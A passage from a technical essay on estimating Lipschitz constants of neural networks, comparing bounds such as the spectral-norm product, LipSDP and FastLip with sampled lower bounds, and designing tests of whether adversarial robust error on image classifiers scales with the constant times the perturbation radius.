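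Over a small region, linear bound propagation is an option that requires less computation. It computes limits on each unit's input that hold throughout the region. A unit is certainly on if both limits are positive and certainly off if both are negative. Only the remaining units have an uncertain slope, and a backward pass through the network uses the slopes to bound the Jacobian. For the ten-layer identity on inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, every unit has a known state and the bound is exactly 1.

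FastLip is an early and very fast method of this kind. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses tighter limits and can split uncertain units into on and off cases. On tiny networks its bounds were comparable to exact values, and it also ran on practical networks that exact solvers could not handle. But each bound covers only its own region, so a test on 10,000 images may need 10,000 separate bounds. As the region grows, more units become uncertain and the bound loosens.

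Jordan and Dimakis measured the error of the other estimates against the exact local Lipschitz constants computed by LipMIP. The first set of networks distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s and had three hidden layers of 20 units. For these, the constants were computed over ℓ∞ balls of size 0.1. The second set was trained on synthetic data and had ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units. For these, the region was the whole unit hypercube. The table converts the reported relative errors into ratios of the estimate to the exact local constant.

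| Estimate | Guarantee | MNIST 1s and 7s | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | Lower bound | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| CLEVER (extrapolates from sampled gradients) | None | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| LipLP (LipMIP with fractional gates) | Upper bound | 1.39 | 4.62 |
| FastLip | Upper bound | 1.63 | 4.88 |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| SeqLip | None | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| Product times √d | Upper bound | 3.13 | 10.97 |

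The sampled gradients were closer to the true constant than the product was, but they were still 33 to 42% too low. LipSDP and SeqLip were designed for the global ℓ2 constant, so some of their error comes from comparing them with a local ℓ∞ constant. The local methods did well on the small MNIST regions and badly on the hypercube, where many units can switch.

The last row includes a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs, to convert the ℓ2 product into an ℓ∞ bound. A gradient's ℓ1 norm is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm, so measuring everything in ℓ2 cannot raise the ratio. The ordinary product was therefore at most about 3.1 times the local ℓ2 constant for the MNIST networks and 11 times for the synthetic ones. Scaman and Virmaux estimate a factor of π per activation layer for wide layers with random directions, which would give a ratio of 31, so their estimate is a poor guide to small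 trained networks.

### From small networks to image classifiers

Khromov and Singh checked J against a nearly exhaustive search, which is possible in two dimensions. They drew 15 points from each of three overlapping clouds in the plane and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all 45 points correctly. J was 135.8 on the training points, and the product was 389.1. They then computed the Jacobian at a million points covering the square from −5 to 5 in each direction, and the largest norm was 144.2. J was 6% below this, and the product was 2.7 times as large. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, where some of the training points lay.

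A second search over a square twice as wide also gave 144.2, but this adds little evidence. Khromov and Singh describe their fully connected networks as having no biases, and the Jacobian of a ReLU network without biases stays the same along any ray from the origin, so the wider square contains no new directions. The search was effectively over a single angle, which is far easier than searching a space of images. Even with only two values per pixel, there are about 10²³⁶ possible 28-by-28 images.

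They next tracked the upper and lower bounds during training on MNIST-1D, a small dataset of 40-value signals. They write that the bounds "rapidly drift apart", which is true of their difference but not generally of their ratio. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, J grew 63-fold during training and the product grew 66-fold, so the looseness ratio barely changed. With 65,536 units, J grew 40-fold and the product only 10-fold, so the ratio fell to about a quarter of its starting value.

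Training does not always make the product looser. Late in training, the two bounds, the product and J, roughly followed power laws in training time. For the network with 256 units, the exponents were 0.59 for the product and 0.46 for J, so training ten times longer would raise the ratio of the product to J by about 35%. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the exponents were 0.22 and 0.29, so the ratio would fall by about 15%.

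Bose gives results for somewhat larger classifiers, including the most quoted pair of numbers. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the product was 727.1 and the steepest slope between any two test images was 19.28, a ratio of 38. This slope is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, based on pairs of images rather than Jacobians, though Bose calls it the actual constant. The slopes seemed to converge as the batches of images grew. The average of the steepest slopes in each batch rose from 7.1 with 50 images to 17.9 with 2,000, while the largest slope in any batch levelled off at about 19.3 from 500 images onwards. But they were converging to the steepest slope between any pair in the test set, which can be far below L.

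The choice of pairs can greatly change the ratio. In Bose's other CIFAR-10 result, the product was almost the same, at 733.2, but the steepest slope was only 2.25, giving a ratio of 326. The products may also be unreliable, because Bose allows either reshaped kernels or full convolution matrices when computing them, and a reshaped kernel can understate a layer's norm.

The MNIST results include LipSDP, so they provide both an upper and a lower bound on the true constant. For one fully connected network, the product was 2,042, the LipSDP upper bound was 801, and the steepest slope between sampled pairs was 18.9. If that LipSDP value is valid, the product was between 2.5 and 108 times too large. A second set of measurements gave 998, 407 and 27.9, for a range from 2.5 to 36. Only the factor of 2.5 is proven, because the true constant could be anywhere between the LipSDP value and the steepest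 sampled slope. Most of the gap that Bose reports lies between those two values.

The gap between the product and J is much larger for ResNet-50. It reached about 40 orders of magnitude when Khromov and Singh trained three copies on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). The product was already about 10²⁷ before training. A factor of 10⁴⁰ spread evenly over 50 weight layers is about 6.3 per layer.

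Over the last 30 epochs, the product rose about 20-fold (an exponent of 7.3), while J rose by about a fifth (an exponent of 0.5). The fit for the product used only four checkpoints, but more frequent measurements of one copy gave nearly the same exponent.

Some of this gap may arise because the calculation gives batch normalisation its own factor instead of folding it into the preceding convolution, which can inflate the product. Treating max-pooling as 1-Lipschitz is an error in the other direction, because ResNet-50's pooling windows overlap. It makes the product too small by a factor of 2, which is negligible compared with a gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

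### Is the truth near the lower bound?

Khromov and Singh argue that J is close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest slope on and around the data. As evidence, they searched for steeper points in several ways and found little.

For the small MNIST-1D network, they expanded the sample from 4,000 training inputs to about a million by adding test inputs and weighted averages of pairs of inputs. The new maximum was still much closer to J than to the product. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms and computed the norm at the midpoint of every pair. These norms tended to be larger than those on ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two.

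They also attacked training images for six convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and recomputed J at the attacked images. J changed by between −6% and +5%. This is a weak test because the attack maximises the loss. Maximising the Jacobian norm directly would be a better test.

Sample size also has a modest effect on J. For ResNet-18, random subsets of 50,000 training images gave a J that was on average 21% below the maximum over the full training set, compared with 11% below for subsets of 200,000 and 6% below for subsets of 400,000. J was still rising by about 6% with each doubling of the sample. At that rate, a tenfold increase in J would require around 40 more doublings.

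But all these searches stay on or near the data, so they cannot rule out steeper points elsewhere. They can also miss rare steep points near the data. If one image in a million falls in a steep region, a sample of 200,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. The evidence therefore supports a claim about typical images and their surroundings, but we can infer much less from it about the global constant L.

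Robust risk at small radii depends on how the network behaves near the data. If the logits never vary by more than 1,000, a slope of 10⁴⁰ can persist over a distance of at most 10⁻³⁷. Regions this steep would affect the average loss only if many inputs were close to them, and then tiny shifts should already cause many errors. Cubuk and colleagues instead found that, for radii below 0.2 pixel levels, the error of ImageNet networks fell roughly in proportion to the radius. Their attacks could have missed some steep regions, but the result makes it unlikely that ordinary images are surrounded by them.

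### When the true constant is itself huge

A large product does not prove that the bound is loose, because the true constant L may also be large. If ten layers each multiply the same coordinate by 10, then L and the product are both 10¹⁰. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that batch normalisation can make L grow exponentially with depth even when no weight matrix stretches any vector.

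In their setting, the input is a whole batch, written as a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies the batch by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and then divides each column by its own length. This division can magnify small changes. If a column has length 0.01, it turns a change of 0.0001 perpendicular to the column into one of 0.01.

The proof compares two batches that are exponentially close together. The columns of the first are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels out exactly, while the columns of the second are very slightly independent. With suitably chosen weights, each round of normalisation strengthens that slight independence until the second batch's columns point in clearly different directions, but the first batch's columns remain dependent at every layer. The outputs therefore end up a fixed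 distance apart even though the inputs were almost identical, and the ratio of output distance to input distance grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The weight matrices all have spectral norm 1, so the product of their norms is 1. This is not a valid bound because it leaves out the factor for normalisation. A valid product must be at least as large as L, so it must also grow exponentially.

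Soleymani and colleagues confirmed the growth in a simulation with two features, using weights chosen layer by layer to produce the effect. The ratio for the constructed pair of batches rose exponentially with depth, while the median and 95th-percentile ratios for random pairs of nearby batches barely changed. A lower bound from random sampling would have missed this growth, so a sampled maximum can be stable without being close to L.

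They also proved that, with a final linear layer added, an exponentially small shift can make the same network misclassify an input whose margin is a constant size.

It is much less clear that this happens in trained classifiers. The theorem depends on specially chosen weights and on normalisation that uses the current batch's statistics. At test time, batch normalisation usually divides by stored values that do not depend on the input, so this mechanism is absent. Some of the ResNet-50 product's size may still reflect the network's true constant, but the theorem does not show that it does.

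Soleymani and colleagues also tested a trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with random noise. Noise that added new singular vectors to the image reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise that changed only its existing singular values. The theory predicts this difference, but pixel noise also adds fine detail that natural images lack, which could cause errors independently of normalisation. The experiment did not measure L.

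### Looseness by depth, architecture and training

Khromov and Singh provide the clearest evidence on depth. They trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST-1D. From two hidden layers onwards, the product P grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3 and J as depth to the power 2.0, so P/J rose by a factor of about 3.3 between two hidden layers and five. Before training, it rose by a factor of about 13 over the same range, because J fell with depth while P rose slightly. A ratio calculated for random weights can therefore be a poor guide to the ratio after training.

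The training method can also change L and the product separately. When Khromov and Singh added a penalty on J to the training loss, the test loss improved but the product hardly changed. In a synthetic experiment, Jordan and Dimakis found that a penalty on squared weights raised the exact local constant compared with no penalty, while training on one-step attacks lowered it the most. A penalty on squared weights tends to reduce the product, so the product and the true constant could move in opposite directions. A single correction factor is therefore unlikely to work, even for networks of the same size.

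The rows in the table below compare the product with different values, which accounts for part of the variation in the ratios. When that value is a sampled lower bound on the true constant, the ratio is only an upper bound on the factor by which the product exceeds the true constant.

| Network | Weights or training | What the product is divided by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 weight layers, points in the plane (Khromov and Singh) | Trained to 100% training accuracy | Largest Jacobian norm in a dense search | 2.7 |
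| Fully connected, 4 weight layers, MNIST 1s and 7s (Jordan and Dimakis) | Trained to separate two digits | Local ℓ2 constant, inferred from exact ℓ∞ values | At most 3.1 |
| Fully connected, 4 weight layers, synthetic data (Jordan and Dimakis) | Trained on ten-input data | Local ℓ2 constant, inferred from exact ℓ∞ values | At most 11 |
| Fully connected, MNIST (Bose) | 4 epochs, 96.9% test accuracy | Steepest slope between test images | 36 and 108 |
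| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 (Bose) | 54% validation accuracy | Steepest slope between test images | 38 and 326 |
| Ten-layer identity, 11 weight layers | Weights set by hand | Exact L | 1,024 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (Khromov and Singh) | 90 epochs with weight decay | Largest Jacobian norm on 200,000 images | About 10⁴⁰ |

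## Comparing networks with different Lipschitz estimates

Measured looseness ratios range from below 3 to about 10⁴⁰, so a network with a larger spectral-norm product than another may have a smaller L. If the test on networks fails, the experiment has to show whether the linear law is wrong or only the estimate of L is bad.

### Designing the comparison

The experimenter needs to vary the Lipschitz constant in several ways, because training method, width, depth and random seed all change other things too. Adversarial training, for example, makes the loss less curved as well as less steep. If a relation between the constant and the risk appears only when training methods differ, the lower curvature may explain it. The relation should therefore also appear within groups of similar networks, such as those that differ only in width. Repeating each setting with several seeds shows how much the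 risk varies by chance.

The networks should have nearly equal clean accuracy, because an attack can't lower accuracy much if it is already low. In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020), one penalty on layer norms was so strong that a ResNet-18 reached only 10.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. An attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 lowered this to 9.8%, while the same attack lowered the unpenalised network's accuracy from 93.2% to 37.0%. The excess error is 0.2 percentage points for the penalised network and 56.2 for the unpenalised one, so the penalised network would rank as far more robust on excess error alone.

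With matched networks, the experimenter can measure the excess at each radius and fit

log(excess) = log A + a·log L + b·log ε.

The linear law requires a = b = 1. If a and b are equal but differ from 1, the excess still depends on L·ε, but not linearly. If b = 1 and a = 0.1, each network's excess grows linearly with ε, but a 100-fold increase in L raises the excess by only 58%, so L is of very little use for predicting which network is at greater risk, or by how much. A study should report the rank correlation between L and the excess separately for each radius, along with the typical factor by which the fit misses the measured values.

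A good fit on the pooled plot is weak evidence by itself. Suppose two networks have Lipschitz constants L that differ by a factor of two, but their excess risk is identical and proportional to the radius ε. With nine radii, each double the last, L·ε explains 96% of the variance in the excess on logarithmic axes even though L has no effect, because the radius varies 256-fold and the constant only twofold. A more useful test is whether L·ε fits better than ε alone, which explains 100% of the variance here.

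Errors in the estimate of L also lower the fitted exponent. Suppose the true exponent a is 1 and the networks' constants typically differ from their average by a factor of 2, but the looseness ratio varies independently by a factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, the errors have four times the variance of the constants, so the fitted exponent is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. An experimenter who used only this estimate would conclude that the Lipschitz constant has little effect on robust error.

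Estimation errors that grow with network size distort the fitted exponent in a different way. In Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks, the product grew with depth with an exponent of 3.3, and J with an exponent of 2.0. If the risk were exactly proportional to J, a fit against the product across depths would give an exponent of 2.0/3.3, or about 0.6, instead of 1.

The analysis should therefore be repeated with the product, with a tighter upper bound such as ECLipsE's, and with J. If the risk follows J but not the product, the product's looseness is probably the reason. If the risk follows none of the three, the average slope of the loss is worth trying next, because it determines the risk at very small radii.

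### The scale of the logits

Better estimates of the Lipschitz constant cannot remove the effect of logit scale. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 multiplies L, the product and J by 10 but leaves the robust error the same at every radius. Scaling one trained network's logits by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 gives eleven networks with identical robust errors, whose constants differ by a factor of up to 1,024. No function of L·ε, linear or not, can give the robust error of all eleven.

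Scaling the logits can also lower the constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) cites the observation that dividing a classifier's logits by its Lipschitz constant L gives a classifier with a constant of 1. A small constant therefore does not by itself limit accuracy. Liang and Huang suggest that it does, using the example of fitting 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4. But that is a regression problem, in which the size of the output matters. A classifier with a constant of 1 can have any decision boundary that a network can produce, but it can't have large margins close to that boundary.

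Log-loss depends on the scale, but not as the linear law predicts. In the earlier two-class example, the margin is 3 and the worst shift lowers it by 10 per unit of distance. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the margin to 30 and the rate at which it falls to 100 per unit.

| ε | Excess log-loss, original | Excess log-loss, logits × 10 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.000000002 | Correct for both |
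| 0.2 | 0.265 | 0.00005 | Correct for both |
| 0.3 | 0.645 | 0.693 | Tied for both |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 10.0 | Wrong for both |

The tenfold increase in L makes the excess log-loss about 38 million times smaller at a radius of 0.1 but about eight times larger at 0.4. Networks with different logit scales could therefore show a negative relation between L and the excess log-loss at one radius and a positive one at another.

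Ordinary training choices change the scale of a network's outputs. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can lower its log-loss further just by enlarging its logits, so longer training tends to raise L. Weight decay counteracts this. The networks that Saito and Roy trained on squared error had to produce outputs near fixed targets, which also limits the scale.

For robust error, dividing L by a typical margin removes the problem. Let M be the median margin of the correctly classified inputs. Dividing both sides of the earlier condition for a possible error, m(x) ≤ √2·L·ε, by M gives

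m(x)/M ≤ √2·(L/M)·ε.

Rescaling the logits does not change L/M. In the two-class example, L/M is 10/3 per unit of distance before the scaling and 100/30 after it. The horizontal axis of the network test for error should therefore be (L/M)·ε.

The median is only a rough summary of the margins. The two networks compared earlier, with margins spread evenly from 0 to 10 and from 4 to 6, both have L = 5 and a median margin of 5, but their bounds on robust error differ greatly. The tenth percentile is a better summary at small radii, since it is 1 for the first network and 4.2 for the second.

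Using the full list of margins avoids having to choose. For each network, the experimenter can find the number k for which the share of inputs with m(x) ≤ √2·L·ε/k best matches the measured error across radii. This k is the factor by which the estimate of L overstates how fast margins fall. If k is about 50 for every network, the estimate is 50 times too large but still good for prediction, whereas it is of little help if k ranges from 5 to 5,000 across networks.

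Accounting for margins does not correct for a function added equally to every logit. Suppose the two logits are 100·x₁ + x₂ and 100·x₁ − x₂. The classifier uses only their difference, 2·x₂, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. But the pair of logits has L = 141, mostly because of the shared term 100·x₁, so the bound √2·L allows the margin to fall by 200 per unit of distance. Removing the shared term would reduce L a hundredfold without changing the predictions, margins or log-loss. Tobler and colleagues' certifier avoids this error by bounding the differences between logits directly.

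### Large layer norms in robust networks

Many methods for improving robustness try to shrink the norm of each layer. According to Liang and Huang, the reasoning is that large layer norms make the global Lipschitz constant large, which makes the local constants large near the data, which lets small shifts change predictions. They challenge the first two steps with constructions and then test the conclusion on trained networks.

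To counter the first step, they construct a ReLU network with arbitrarily large layer norms and L = 0. In a two-coordinate version, one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1,000 and the second by 0, and the next layer does the reverse, so the output is always zero. The product of the norms is a million, and replacing 1,000 with larger numbers increases it without limit.

The same two layers, which always output zero, could run alongside a useful classifier and add their zero to its output. The combined network would have a product of at least a million but exactly the same predictions, margins and robust error as the useful classifier alone.

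Their second construction makes L arbitrarily large without harming robustness. It assumes that inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the regions an adversary can reach from two classes never overlap. A network can then stay close to the correct constant value throughout each region and classify every shifted input correctly. All the data lie in the unit cube. Liang and Huang add two more cubes well outside it, separated by a narrow gap, and require the network's outputs on them to differ by at least 1. If the gap is 0.001 wide, the slope across it is at least 1,000. Narrowing the gap raises L without limit, but robustness doesn't suffer because no input shifted by at most ε reaches the gap.

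The separation assumption seems realistic for small images. Yang and colleagues (2020), whom Liang and Huang cite, found that the classes in CIFAR-10 are separated by much more than twice the radii commonly used in attacks. But the construction shows only that such networks exist. Training might never produce a network that is steep far from the data, or might produce one only if it is also steep near the data.

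Liang and Huang trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with three types of regularisation: weight decay, singular value clipping and norm decay. Singular value clipping reduces any singular value of a convolution above a chosen limit to that limit. Norm decay, their own method, penalises each layer's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, which is its largest absolute column or row sum. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. At 4/255 and 8/255, almost none of the regularised networks classified any image correctly.

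The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, both in per cent, for unregularised networks and for the strongest setting of each method in their main comparison.

| Network | No regularisation | Weight decay, 10⁻² | Clipping at 0.5 | ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻² | ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4 / 60.2 | 91.6 / 56.3 | 87.6 / 48.8 | 88.1 / 56.5 | 91.8 / 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 93.6 / 35.2 | 92.5 / 24.5 | 93.0 / 20.0 |
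| SENet-18 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 93.8 / 30.5 | 92.3 / 33.6 | 93.0 / 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.8 / 34.8 | 93.6 / 23.7 | 93.9 / 27.7 | 93.7 / 29.2 | 93.4 / 23.2 |

Strong regularisation lowered accuracy under attack in all 16 comparisons, by 7.8 percentage points on average. Differences in clean accuracy do not explain this. The ResNet-18 with ℓ∞ norm decay had almost the same clean accuracy as the unregularised one (93.0% and 93.2%), but its excess error was 73.0 points, compared with 56.2 for the unregularised network.

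The main comparison used four regularisation strengths for each method, which gives 16 series of four networks. In every series, the rank correlation between weaker regularisation and accuracy under attack is positive, and it averages about 0.7. If robust error grew with the Lipschitz constant, we would expect a negative correlation, since weaker regularisation allows larger norms. But much of the pattern comes from the strongest setting. Without it, the average correlation is about 0.3 and four of the series have a negative correlation.

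An even stronger setting, clipping singular values at 0.1, doesn't fit the pattern. It gave a ResNet-18 with 44.1% accuracy under attack, the highest of any ResNet-18 in the experiments. The results also seem quite noisy. The two weakest levels of weight decay gave ResNet-18 accuracies of 33.9% and 40.9%, on either side of the unregularised network's 37.0%. Liang and Huang report one figure per setting, with no spread over seeds.

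Accuracy under attack differs more between architectures than it changes with most of the regularisation. Without regularisation, VGG-11 kept 60.2% accuracy under attack and the other three kept 35 to 37%. If VGG-11 also had the smallest product of Lipschitz constant and shift size, a plot of all the networks together would show robust error rising strongly with the product, even if the two were unrelated within each architecture. If VGG-11 had the largest product, error would appear to fall as the product grew.

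### Why small layer norms need not mean a small product

Batch normalisation complicates these results because it can cancel the effect of a penalty on the preceding convolution. If the penalty makes the convolution's weights ten times smaller, each channel's standard deviation also becomes about ten times smaller. The normalisation layer divides by that standard deviation, so its own norm rises about tenfold and the network computes nearly the same function. In some of Liang and Huang's runs, the norms of the normalisation layers exploded, which they interpret as compensation for the smaller norms elsewhere.

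Some of the regularised networks may therefore have had products as large as those of the ordinary ones. To rule this out, Liang and Huang repeated norm decay while capping the norm of every normalisation layer at 5. With a mild penalty, accuracy under attack stayed about the same as in the unregularised networks, and strong penalties often ruined the classifier. VGG-11 did best, with its accuracy under attack rising from 60.2% to 64.9% in one setting. But the cap is loose, because ten layers with norms of 5 still contribute a factor of about 10 million to the product.

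Regularisation also changes how a network trains. If a layer's output does not depend on the scale of its weights, halving the weights doubles the gradient with respect to them, so each training step is four times as large relative to the weights. A network with smaller weights in such layers has effectively trained at a higher learning rate, which could affect its robustness independently of L.

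Liang and Huang's explanation is that limiting the norms makes it harder for a network to be smooth near the data while staying accurate. They didn't measure local Lipschitz constants, so this remains a guess. The results do show that reducing layer norms is not a dependable way to lower robust error.

They also compared the layer norms of robust and ordinary networks. They trained the same four architectures with three forms of adversarial training to make them robust, then computed the ℓ∞ norm of every layer. The robust networks had norms similar to or larger than those of the ordinary networks, and much larger in some architectures. If robust error rose with layer norms, the robust networks should have had smaller ones.

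The comparison covers individual layers, though, and networks with similar layers can have very different products of layer norms. If each of 18 layers has a norm 20% larger in one network than in another, the product is 27 times larger. Liang and Huang did not report the products or the margins, so their results do not test the product across networks. They do make it unlikely that the product would pass such a test when ordinary and adversarially trained networks are compared.

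Liang and Huang attacked a published CIFAR-10 network that Li and colleagues had built to have a small Lipschitz constant. Its convolutions are orthogonal, so their spectral norm is at most 1. It had 72.2% clean accuracy and 8.4% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks of the time, whose layer norms were not limited, reached 59.5% robust accuracy. This does not contradict the orthogonal network's guarantee, which is for ℓ2 shifts. An ℓ∞ shift of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which can reduce the margin of a network with L = 1 by up to 2.46. A loss of that size matters more when margins are small, as they usually are in a network with such a small constant.

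### Estimates made near the data

Some quantities measured near the data do predict differences between networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found this for the average gradient norm. The constructed network with the steep gap outside the data would have a huge L but an ordinary average gradient norm, so the gradient norm would correctly predict that it is robust.

Yang and colleagues also argued for controlling local Lipschitz constants. According to Liang and Huang, Yang's group proved that when classes are separated, a function with small local Lipschitz constants can classify every input correctly under attack. Local smoothness and accuracy are therefore compatible in principle, but the function is defined using the true data distribution, so the proof does not give a network that anyone could train.

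Local upper bounds provide guaranteed estimates for the test. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extend their layer-by-layer method to a ball around a chosen input. Like linear bound propagation, the local version calculates the range of values that can enter each unit when the input stays in the ball, then uses it to narrow the range of possible slopes. For example, if the input to a tanh unit always lies between 1 and 2, its slope lies between 0.07 and 0.42, so the unit shrinks every difference by more than half. Narrower slopes in one layer also limit the values entering the next, so the improvements accumulate.

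For a small enough ball, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre, and Xu and Sivaranjani report values close to those from automatic differentiation. The upper and lower bounds are then nearly equal, which never happens for the global constant of a large network. They also report that their estimates "closely align with network robustness", but this is weaker than the proportionality that the network test requires.

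With local bounds, the experimenter can also make a prediction for each input. Suppose input A has a margin of 2 and a local constant of 1, and input B has a margin of 4 and a local constant of 20. The bound guarantees A up to a radius of 2/(√2·1) = 1.41 and B up to 4/(√2·20) = 0.14, provided each local constant holds over a ball around its input at least as large as that radius. B should therefore fail first, even though its margin is twice as large. With one L for the whole network, the experimenter would predict that A fails first. Testing thousands of such predictions within a single network removes the differences in training and architecture that confound the comparison between networks.

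To compare average local constants between networks, the experimenter must still divide by the margins.

### Two networks with bounds 500-fold apart

Newhouse and colleagues trained two networks that make the size of the predicted effect easy to check. Both are fully connected ReLU networks with layers 256 units wide, trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, and both classify about 45% of clean images correctly. One was trained with weight decay and AdamW, a widely used optimiser. The other was trained with Muon, an optimiser that limits the spectral norm of each weight update, and a "soft cap" that shrinks the large singular values of the weight matrices after every step. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is 7,618.8 for the AdamW network and 15.2 for the Muon network.

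These bounds are products of layer norms, measured with each vector's ℓ2 length divided by the square root of its number of entries. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, dividing the bounds by √(3,072/10), or about 17.5, gives the ordinary spectral-norm products, which are about 435 and 0.87. The ratio between the networks' bounds is 501 in either unit.

If error depended only on the product times ε, the capped network would need an ε 501 times larger to reach the same error as the ordinary one. For example, the capped network at ε = 5.01 would have the same error as the ordinary network at ε = 0.01.

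Newhouse and colleagues attacked both networks on 2,000 test images at a range of ℓ2 radii. The capped network kept higher accuracy as the radius grew. The average probability it gave the correct class started lower than the ordinary network's but fell much more slowly. The researchers take this as confirming a link between the Lipschitz bound and robustness, and the direction of the result is consistent with that. They do not give the ratio of the radii at which the two networks reach equal error.

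The ratio is very unlikely to stay constant at 501. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of at most 27.7 in ℓ2 turns any CIFAR-10 image into uniform grey. An adversary allowed shifts of that size can make all images identical, so no classifier can get more than about 10% of them right. For the ratio to hold, the ordinary network would have to reach the same 90% error at a radius of 27.7/501 = 0.055, equivalent to changing every pixel by a quarter of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. Liang and Huang's unregularised networks still classified 35 to 60% of images correctly when every pixel could change by a full level. Those networks were convolutional and may behave differently, but it would be surprising if a shift this small raised the ordinary network's error from 55% to 90%.

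The margins probably explain part of the shortfall. The capped network is less confident on clean images, which suggests that its logits are closer together, as expected when a cap limits their size. The scale-free prediction for the ratio of radii is 501 times the ratio of the capped network's typical margin to the ordinary network's. If the capped network's margins were a tenth as large, the predicted ratio would be 50.

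The two networks were also trained with different optimisers. *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2024) reports that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent are significantly more robust to input perturbations than networks trained with adaptive methods, a family that includes AdamW. The choice of optimiser may affect robustness through the Lipschitz constant or in some other way, and comparing a single pair of networks can't separate the two. Nor can it establish the shape of the relation, because if the network with the larger Lipschitz estimate also has the larger robust error, increasing curves of many shapes fit both points.

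The ratio test needs no new training, because Newhouse and colleagues have released both trained networks and the data behind the accuracy curves in a public repository, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks* (2025). Anyone can read off the two radii at several levels of error, compute the margins, and compare the result with the raw prediction of 501 and the scale-free prediction.

A full network test would take only a little more work. Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 similar networks while comparing optimisers and constraints, but published robustness curves for only two of them. The networks' Lipschitz bounds spanned roughly three orders of magnitude. Each run takes less than five minutes on one GPU, so retraining all 1,600 would take at most about 133 hours. Attacking those with similar clean accuracy would show whether robust error follows the product of the Lipschitz constant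 and the shift size, that product divided by the margin, or neither.

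## Deciding when the estimate is too loose to use

An estimate of L that is 38 times too high may still be usable, depending on the purpose. Proving robustness requires a valid upper bound that is small compared with the network's margins. Ranking networks by L can work even with a large looseness ratio, provided the ratio is about the same for every network. Predicting how much the error will rise requires the slope of the measured curve, which even the exact L may not give. In the steep-interval example, L was 10 but the per-input risk rose at a rate of only 0.199.

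If the product is exactly 50 times too large for every network, it still ranks the networks correctly by L, but it certifies only a fiftieth of the radius that L would.

### When a guarantee is empty

The bound on the loss, R(0) + λ·L·ε, is uninformative once it exceeds the loss's maximum value. Log-loss has no maximum, but uniform guessing among ten classes gives a log-loss of 2.30, so a bound above that does not guarantee that the network beats guessing on shifted inputs. With a clean risk of 0.3 and λ = √2, the bound passes 2.30 when L·ε reaches 1.42.

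The check for robust error compares each image's margin with √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius. The Lipschitz bound guarantees robustness only for images whose margins exceed this threshold. If almost no image has a margin that large, the bound guarantees almost nothing, even if the network is robust in practice.

Bose's CIFAR-10 network had a product of 727.1, and its steepest slope between test images was 19.28. For an image with a margin of 10, the product gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 10/(√2 × 727.1) = 0.0097. Certifying an image at 36/255, or about 0.14, a common test radius for CIFAR-10, would require a margin of 145.

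The estimate of 19.28 is a lower bound on L, so it cannot certify the image. If it were a valid upper bound, the certified radius would be 0.37 and the image would pass easily. Any valid upper bound on the global constant must be at least 19.28, so none could certify this image beyond 0.37.

The same formula gives the largest L that would certify the image. For a margin of 10 and a radius of 36/255, it is 10/(√2 × 0.141) = 50. Since 50 lies between the steepest sampled slope, 19.28, and the product, 727.1, a tighter upper bound might certify the image, but it would have to be about 15 times smaller than the product. On Bose's MNIST networks, LipSDP improved on the product by a factor of only 2.5. If the steepest sampled slope had been 60, no valid global bound could have been as low as 50, and only a local bound could have certified the image.

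Rescaling the weights is worth trying before running a slow solver. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST. The product bound on its Lipschitz constant was 26.78, which ECLipsE lowered to 17.88 in just under five minutes. Searching for the best scaling of each hidden unit, which leaves the network's function unchanged, lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds. This was about 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time. For networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, they report that the remaining gap between the rescaled product and ECLipsE's bound almost vanished.

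### Checking a ranking or a prediction

When ranking networks, the spread of the looseness ratios matters more than their size. If the ratios range from 3 to 12, a network whose product is twice another's could still have the smaller L. The order is reliable only when the products differ by more than a factor of four.

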